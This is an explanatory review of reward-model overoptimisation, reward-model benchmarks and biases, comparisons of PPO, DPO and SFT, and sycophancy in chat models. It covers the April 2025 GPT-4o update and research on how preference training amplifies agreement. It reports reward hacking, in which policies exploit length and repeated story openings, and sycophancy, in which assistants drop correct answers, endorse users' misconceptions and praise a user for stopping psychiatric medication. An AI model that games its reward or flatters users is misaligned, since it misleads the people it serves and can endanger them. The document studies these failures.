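In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting the reward for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on length.

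One likely reason is that length is only one of many cues a policy can exploit. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories and looked at the best-scoring version of each. In one setting, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A length correction would not address this repetition.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists some broader remedies. Developers can estimate the reward model's uncertainty and account for it in the score, retrain the model on targeted examples, or merge the parameters of several models. A method called ODIN splits the reward into components to separate the part the policy exploits from the rest.

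### What a benchmark predicts

Developers can't run a full training experiment for every reward model they consider, so they usually compare models on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished messages from real chatbot users. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The wrong answers may contain a factual error, be off topic, or break an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u".

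Ties is a set of 102 prompts that each have many right answers. For example, a request for a colour of the rainbow has seven. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gaps among the right answers. This would also matter for the grieving user if all three condolences are acceptable, because training would magnify any arbitrary preference the reward model had for one of them.

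Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best reached 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models. Of their 18 best, 8 were trained on the data twice, although developers usually stop after one pass.

They then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87. They also tested 17 reward models in PPO, always starting from the same policy, Tülu 3 8B after SFT. This policy averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks, and a DPO version trained on the same preference data as their reward models averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO version, while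 very weak reward models produced worse policies.

Best-of-$n$ sampling closely resembles the benchmark, because in both the reward model picks the best of a few answers from models that don't change. PPO changes the policy in response to the scores, so the reward model soon has to score answers that no benchmark contains.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. They had been trained from a different model than the policy, typically Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 instead of the Tülu model, even though both were built on the same base model. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the performance gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished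 reward model. They tested only one policy, so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 paper by Razin and others, gives another reason why accuracy isn't enough. The spread of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose two reward models rank three answers identically, but one scores them 0, 1 and 2 and the other 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. Their accuracy is the same, but the second gives advantages a hundredth as large, so an ordinary policy gradient update barely changes the policy. GRPO would remove this difference because it divides by the standard deviation. The spread also depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly.

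### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model produces text instead of a number. It reads two answers and names the better one, sometimes after writing out its reasons. On RewardBench 2, general chat models used this way did best on tasks where reasoning helps most. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on mathematics, compared with 77.6% for the model with the highest overall average, which outputs a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall average was lower, at 79.5%.

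Raychev and colleagues tested whether written reasoning makes a judge better for training. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its labels to train two kinds of judge with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. One was trained by SFT to give only a verdict, while the other reasoned first and was trained by GRPO, with a reward for matching the gold model's verdict. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a larger model's reasoning raised it only to 64.7%.

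At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on a fixed set of stories. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train policies by online DPO, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak score from the gold model in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three.

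Even among reasoning judges, the most accurate did not produce the best policy. A judge trained for 250 steps, with an accuracy of 79.2%, produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained with other judges. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4-billion-parameter one after about 320. Gao and colleagues found a smaller effect of policy size, although they measured KL divergence instead of steps.

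The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so these results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The gold model may also have favoured verdict-only judges, because it was one too and came from the same Qwen3 family. When Raychev and colleagues asked a much larger Qwen model to compare the best policies, the verdict-only side won just 42 of 80 comparisons.

In the same experiments, larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Lowering β also raised the gold score across the tested range, from 0.1 down to 0.002. Policies in that experiment stayed close to the reference model, so a strong penalty mostly prevented useful learning.

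### Combining several judges

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. If three models score a strange reply 4, 1 and 0, and all three score an ordinary reply 2, the strange reply ranks higher under the first model alone, but the ordinary reply ranks higher under both the average and the lowest score. When the models' errors are independent, averaging the scores of four models halves the typical error.

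Aouad and colleagues note that ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores can reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and others (2023), whom they cite, conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Averaging can't remove an error that every model in the ensemble shares, and models trained on the same pairs from the same base are likely to share many. Raychev and colleagues used one reasoning judge instead of several models and took a majority vote among 5 or 16 of its judgements. This raised accuracy only modestly, and they used single judgements in training to save computation.

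### Values inherited from the base model

One source of shared errors is the language model a reward model starts from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They used 54 prompts, half of them variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. They took the possible answers from dictionaries compiled by psychologists. Some of the words, such as "success" and "skills", concern agency, the pursuit of individual goals, while others, such as "love" and "friends", concern communion, or relationships with other people.

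When ranking answers for the greatest thing, Llama-based models placed agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflect the words' meaning and not just their familiarity. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. It was also relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words for both groups among the ten highest-scoring words in the whole shared vocabulary, by an average of 5 to 0 for Gemma and 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama.

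Results from a dictionary of moral words were less clear. Gemma-based models ranked words related to sanctity higher than Llama-based models did for both the greatest thing and the worst thing, so the higher rankings can't simply mean that they value sanctity more.

Christian and colleagues found the same agency and communion difference in the word probabilities of the language models themselves, including versions without chat training. They also compared pairs of chat models by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which serves as the implicit reward in DPO, and gave little weight to words that both models were unlikely to produce. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" for Llama relative to Gemma.

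To see whether preference data would remove the difference, they trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early on but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In their experiments, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even with that much data, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 still differed from both of the others, and it leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma's.

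The gap was also striking between two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too. So a lot of data doesn't guarantee that the gap will close, but ordinary training on as much data might still close it.

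One-word answers are far simpler than a message of condolence, so the practical effect on such a message is unknown. But the finding complicates Malik and colleagues' advice to build the reward model from the same family as the policy. The base model's biases already enter the formula for the best policy through the reference model. A reward model from the same family may share those biases, which would make it less able to correct them.

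### Whose opinions score highest

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with people's opinions. One dataset contains 493 questions from American opinion polls. For each question, Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the models matched people in general varied a lot, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 (1 is a perfect match) on a second dataset of people's conversations with chatbots.

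The reward models ranked the groups more consistently, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. On the poll questions, they agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could steer the models away from their biases.

Converting the scores into percentages makes these figures hard to interpret. If a reward model gives every answer a similar score, the percentages will be nearly equal. The model will then appear to match any group whose members are evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about their views. The result is better evidence that reward models treat groups unequally than that they reflect Southern opinions.

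Individual tastes are harder still to capture. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of good answers in which only the chosen one followed a particular user's criteria. The highest accuracy in any subject area was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash. Reward models that output a number were sometimes close behind, and in one area the best of them beat GPT-5.1 by eight points. But in the main test the models received no information about the user. Human raters also found the rejected answers slightly less helpful, scoring them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A model could therefore do better than chance by judging general quality alone, so 76% probably overstates how well one could serve a person with unusual tastes.

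### Benchmark rank and social bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores are also less biased, using 24 models with published scores on the original RewardBench. The scores were closely related to accuracy on safety and ethics questions, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Higher-ranked models also avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. There was no such benefit for gender, where the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance.

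An overall bias score can hide these differences. One test pairs a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that contradicts it. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, favoured the contradicting sentence in 49% of pairs, which looks neutral.

| Type of stereotype | Share of pairs in which Skywork-8B favoured the sentence against the stereotype |
|---|---|
| Religion | 60% |
| Race | 57% |
| Profession | 42% |
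| Gender | 36% |
| All pairs | 49% |

The measured bias also depends on the test. The reward model ArmoRM showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations. But in the stereotype test, it favoured gender stereotypes in about two-thirds of pairs, the strongest preference among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth. Changing the wording of the prompt also altered some results considerably.

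Reward models that avoid stereotypes can favour irrelevant text instead. InternLM2-7B was the only one of the five that avoided stereotypes overall, but between a stereotypical sentence and an irrelevant one, it favoured the irrelevant one 56% of the time. An explicit instruction to continue the text removed both this preference and the model's overall avoidance of stereotypes.

The correlations for race and religion may have little to do with the quality that RewardBench measures. They disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same base-model family, so a model's family predicts these biases better than its RewardBench rank does.

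## Experiments comparing training methods

Researchers compare training methods by training models from the same starting point and having judges compare the answers. They test whether preference training improves on SFT alone, and whether policy-gradient methods such as PPO improve on direct methods such as DPO. The early experiments used paid human judges. Most later ones use a language model as the judge, or a test with known answers, which limits what researchers can learn from them about conversation.

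### Preference training against SFT alone

Stiennon and colleagues used about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the poster. They fine-tuned models to imitate these summaries (SFT), then trained some of the models further with a reward model and PPO. Labellers preferred the summaries from a PPO model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. For an SFT model ten times as large, the figure was only 43%.

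The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over the SFT models at 6.7 billion parameters. After correcting for length, labellers still preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. They also gave its summaries full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

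Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar trial on requests from OpenAI's customers, and tested only on prompts from customers who had contributed none of the training prompts. Their best-known result is that labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, with 175 billion. But GPT-3 is a base model, so this result combines the effects of SFT and preference training. Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model separates out the effect of preference training. When both had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. They preferred it to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, although they came from the same two suppliers.

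InstructGPT also learned from human rankings that the SFT model never used, and its training took about twelve times as much computation as the SFT model's. More example answers might have closed some of the gap, but the trial didn't test this.

PPO pushed scores below GPT-3's on standard tests including two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), one of choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag), and one of French-to-English translation. To counter this, OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the training, which raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other three stayed below. A stronger KL penalty couldn't replace the pretraining text, because it cut the reward substantially and still didn't fully restore the reading scores.

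Later trials on public data also show that preference training can beat SFT, though it doesn't always. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare chat answers. It preferred DPO's answers to the SFT model's in 53% of cases, preferred the SFT model's in 16%, and called the rest ties. For PPO, the figures were 58% and 13%. But RRHF, another method that learns directly from rankings, did slightly worse than SFT.

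The choice of preference data also matters. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model separately on 14 preference datasets. The model's average score on a range of tests was 56.8 before this training and between 51.5 and 61.0 after it, and three of the datasets lowered the score. The best data raised scores for instruction following and truthfulness by more than eight points, while scores for factual knowledge hardly changed.

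### PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues also compared PPO with DPO by training Llama 2 7B with each method on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, again with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO won 42% of the judged pairs, tied 28% and lost 30%, so it won 58% of those with a winner. Zeng and colleagues reprint these figures in their 2026 tutorial, without a new trial, to help support the view that reinforcement learning is a necessary step. Results from one dataset and one judge are limited evidence for that view.

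PPO has a reputation for needing careful tuning, and it does need it for programming. With small batches, PPO lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% after SFT to 18.0%. When Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy, the success rate rose to 44.4%. The same changes made little difference for chat. A reward model not used in training gave the untuned PPO model 0.706 and the tuned one 0.718, compared with 0.611 for DPO. Tuning therefore doesn't seem to explain PPO's lead on chat, though a reward model may overrate a policy optimised against another reward model.

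Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller lead. They trained models with both methods on five datasets, using the same starting model and preference pairs in each comparison.

| Type of test | PPO's average score minus DPO's |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Average of all types | +0.7 |

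PPO's lead in safety is misleading because it comes entirely from one dataset, votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. Both methods made the model much less safe when trained on that dataset, but DPO reduced safety more. With the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on safety. PPO's lead in coding, by contrast, appears with all five datasets.

The choice of algorithm mattered far less than the choice of data, which changed DPO's average score by up to 9.5 points. The reward model mattered mainly for mathematics. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the PPO model gained five points on school maths problems but only 0.6 on average. In later experiments by Malik and colleagues, PPO with most reward models did about as well as DPO, which also suggests that the difference between the two algorithms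 is small.

### Fresh answers against a fixed set

PPO and DPO differ in their losses and in where their training answers come from, so either difference could explain a gap in their performance. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) held the loss fixed by using the IPO loss in both an offline and an online version. The offline version learned from an existing set of preference pairs. The online version learned from the policy's new answers, labelled by a preference model trained on the same pairs, so it used no additional human judgements.

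A separate gold model scored the results on four datasets. Both the online and offline versions over-optimised, but the online version generally scored higher at the same KL divergence, and its peak score was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness, and smaller for Chatbot Arena conversations and harmlessness. Better tuning can't explain the online version's advantage, because Tang and colleagues pooled offline results from many settings but used a single, lightly tuned setting online.

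They then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the narrower range of the fixed answers nor their quality accounted for it convincingly, and using larger policies didn't remove it. The offline policies were better than the online ones at predicting which of two answers would win, yet they wrote worse answers. Building the fixed dataset from answers close to those the starting model would write did help, which is roughly what the first round of online training does.

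Xu and colleagues found the same effect in their safety experiments. DPO on an existing safety dataset produced a model that answered safely only 55.4% of the time, while PPO reached 99.5%. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Iterative DPO, a form of online DPO, reached 99.7% after two rounds, but its helpfulness score stayed well below PPO's.

For ordinary chat, the benefit of iterating DPO depends on the comparison. PPO beat iterative DPO 36% of the time and lost 28% of the time, a narrower lead than it had over plain DPO. But when GPT-4 compared each model with the SFT model, iterative DPO won 54% of the time and plain DPO 53%, which is no real improvement.

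For a fair comparison, researchers must also choose what to hold equal. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) gives iterative DPO a third of the prompts in each of three rounds, so that it uses no more prompts overall than an offline method. Iterative DPO still uses more compute, because it generates eight answers to every prompt. Tang and colleagues equalised KL divergence and did not try to equalise compute. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore reasonably prefer the offline method even if it produces a slightly worse model.

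### Twenty versions of DPO

Papers that propose a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they use different models, data and tests. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 20 versions of DPO, including plain DPO, in one codebase and used each to train a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters five times. The training data and the test both came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% correct. ORPO did best, with 53.9%, but its lead was not statistically significant after correction for 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, with a lower score of 38.2%.

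These results don't show that the losses are equivalent. Scores for the same method typically varied by about two points between runs. With five runs per method and such a strict correction, the test would reliably detect only leads of roughly seven points or more. The paper's estimate of one point looks far too low. Li also used default settings instead of tuning each method. SimPO's poor result may partly reflect its scale factor, which was set to 0.1, the same value as DPO's β, although the two parameters do different jobs.

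Li's other main finding is that rankings change with model size. Strict marking requires an answer to follow a set format, while flexible marking accepts the right number wherever it appears.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of GRPO | 58.0% | not run | not run |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
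| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Li emphasises that SimPO goes from worst to best as model size increases, but under flexible marking it is second from last at the larger size, so much of its apparent rise comes from formatting. SFT's fall from first to last among the offline methods is more robust because it appears under both kinds of marking. But a software bug made repeated runs identical, and Li reran only the smaller models after fixing it, so each result at 7 billion parameters amounts to a single run.

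These results do not bear directly on open-ended chat. Li did not test conversation or instruction following, and the grieving user could receive several good replies, while a maths problem has one right number. The results hardly carried over even to harder maths. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on competition problems, where the GRPO version fell from first to fourth. An earlier comparison that Li cites, by Spangher and others (2025), covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs but only one model size.

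In an experiment on chat itself, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several of these losses and found that all of them improved on the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge, their constrained version of DPO won 25.15% of comparisons and plain DPO won 24.60%. The benchmark has only 805 instructions, which gives each figure a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the half-point gap means very little. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult requests, their method led DPO by 3.7 points. Li's finding may therefore extend to some chat tests, but these results don't establish that, especially as the winning method was the researchers' own.

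### What the judges measure

AlpacaEval has become popular because it is cheap to run. A GPT-4 model compares two answers to each instruction and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. MT-Bench, another common test, has 80 multi-turn questions. Both depend on the judge model's biases, including favoring long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate corrected for length. Yang and colleagues name DPO as their method's closest rival on the raw win rate but SimPO on the corrected one, so the choice of figure can affect which method looks better.

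Ivison and colleagues' results suggest a further problem, which is that a language-model judge preferred PPO's answers to DPO's even though PPO's seem to have followed checkable instructions less well. Their instruction-following score combines two versions of AlpacaEval, which use a language-model judge, with IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on the first version too, yet its combined score was only 0.1 points higher. PPO must therefore have done at least roughly three points worse on IFEval.

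The ranking of methods may also depend on model size. Li found that the ranking of SFT and DPO changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The policies in these newer chat trials had between 7 and 13 billion, so the ranking could change again in the far larger models that companies deploy.

### Better comparisons

The studies agree most clearly that good preference data matters, but they disagree about what makes it good. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that keeping only the judgements of attentive users improved DPO for two models and two datasets. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and the quality of the rejected answers matters much less. On this account, a wider contrast between the two answers in a pair helps mostly because the chosen answer is better. Ivison and colleagues found that correctly picking the better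 answer mattered more than the quality of the answers being compared. The two findings may be compatible, because more careful judging improves the chosen answers even when the pool of answers stays the same.

More elaborate ways of choosing which pairs to judge may not help much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection in online DPO with language models as judges, and found that random selection was hard to beat.

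Ivison and colleagues also found that data generated and judged by language models generally worked better than human comparisons. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. But AlpacaEval also uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, so some of UltraFeedback's lead in instruction following could come from training a model on GPT-4's preferences and then evaluating it with a similar model. Measuring how much of the lead remains without this effect would require repeating the comparison with human raters.

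## What deployed chat models show about flattery

Sycophancy is a chat model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or unwarranted. It is the best documented in deployed models of the faults that researchers have linked to preference training. The link is plausible because people choose between answers partly by how pleasant they are to read, but it is much less clear how much of the sycophancy comes from preference training.

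Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for several forms of sycophancy. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They gave up correct answers when the user merely doubted them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

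A model can also flatter without stating anything false, by affirming the user's actions or self-image. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. For example, the grieving user might ask whether they had been right to stay away from the hospital, and the model might simply assure them that they had. But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so a test must first establish whether the user is right.

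### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI completed the release the next day, and users soon complained that the model flattered them. In one widely shared exchange, the model congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

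OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), an independent developer, called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

According to the second account, OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

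A modest change in weights could do this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points above the frank one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points. If β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the frank reply's odds by about 55 in the first case and divides them by about 7 in the second.

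OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions on measures such as ratings and usage, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had gone into the reward, so if users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

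OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish each update's known limitations.

Outsiders could check the model's replies and the timing of the rollback. They could also see that the system prompt had changed, which MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentioned as a possible cause. They couldn't check the reward weights, the test results or the claim that the primary signal had lost influence. Those details come only from OpenAI, whose explanation is credible, partly because the company admitted to a bad decision.

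Even someone with full access couldn't determine from this one incident how much each stage of training contributes. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, and OpenAI published no comparison of versions that each left one change out. If the changes were harmless separately and harmful together, there is no single correct way to attribute a share of the harm to each. The version OpenAI restored had also gone through preference training, so the incident is evidence about a change in the reward, not about preference training as such. The incident did show, as laboratory tests had not, that a model can please users in a short trial and still have a fault that becomes obvious within days.

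### What people reward when they compare answers

Sharma and colleagues looked in the preference data for the source of sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer was preferred, in effect a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

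Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a win, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can magnify a small advantage. For example, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, which at β = 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by 11.

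However, an answer that matches the user's beliefs may also be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

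Much, but not all, of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So the reward for flattery seems to depend heavily on who compares the answers and what the developer asks them to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so they couldn't show how much of the difference would appear in a trained model's behaviour.

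People also find it hard to reject flattery about subjects they don't know. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write answers to 266 misconceptions. They asked crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, to choose between a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

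### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with a false belief. Suppose the reference model agrees with probability $a$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers. From the formula for the best policy, the new probability of agreement is

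$$a' = \frac{a\,m_1}{a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0},$$

which is higher than $a$ exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of this β.) When the penalty is strong, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When it is weak, a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

For example, suppose the reference model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half, and every correction scores 1. Nine-tenths of the agreeing answers score 0, and the rest score 3 because they are very charming, so the average reward for agreeing is only 0.3.

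| β | Average weight of agreeing answers | Average weight of corrections | Agreement under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.22 | 47% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 85% |

The same reward model therefore reduces sycophancy under a strong penalty and greatly increases it under a weak one.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

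Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results with the Claude 2 reward model. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the model repeated users' mistakes less often, while reinforcement learning made it repeat them more often. The model also gave more biased feedback on users' arguments during reinforcement learning, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief tends to reward agreement with it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly.

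Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily reduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even if the user was factually wrong. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained on rubrics that emphasised these values, and 36.9% of the time when trained on rubrics that suppressed them. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to show this effect, and with randomly chosen values the effect went in both directions.

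### Earlier training, system prompts and memory

If preference training were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how often it flattered people who asked for advice.

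| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
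| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

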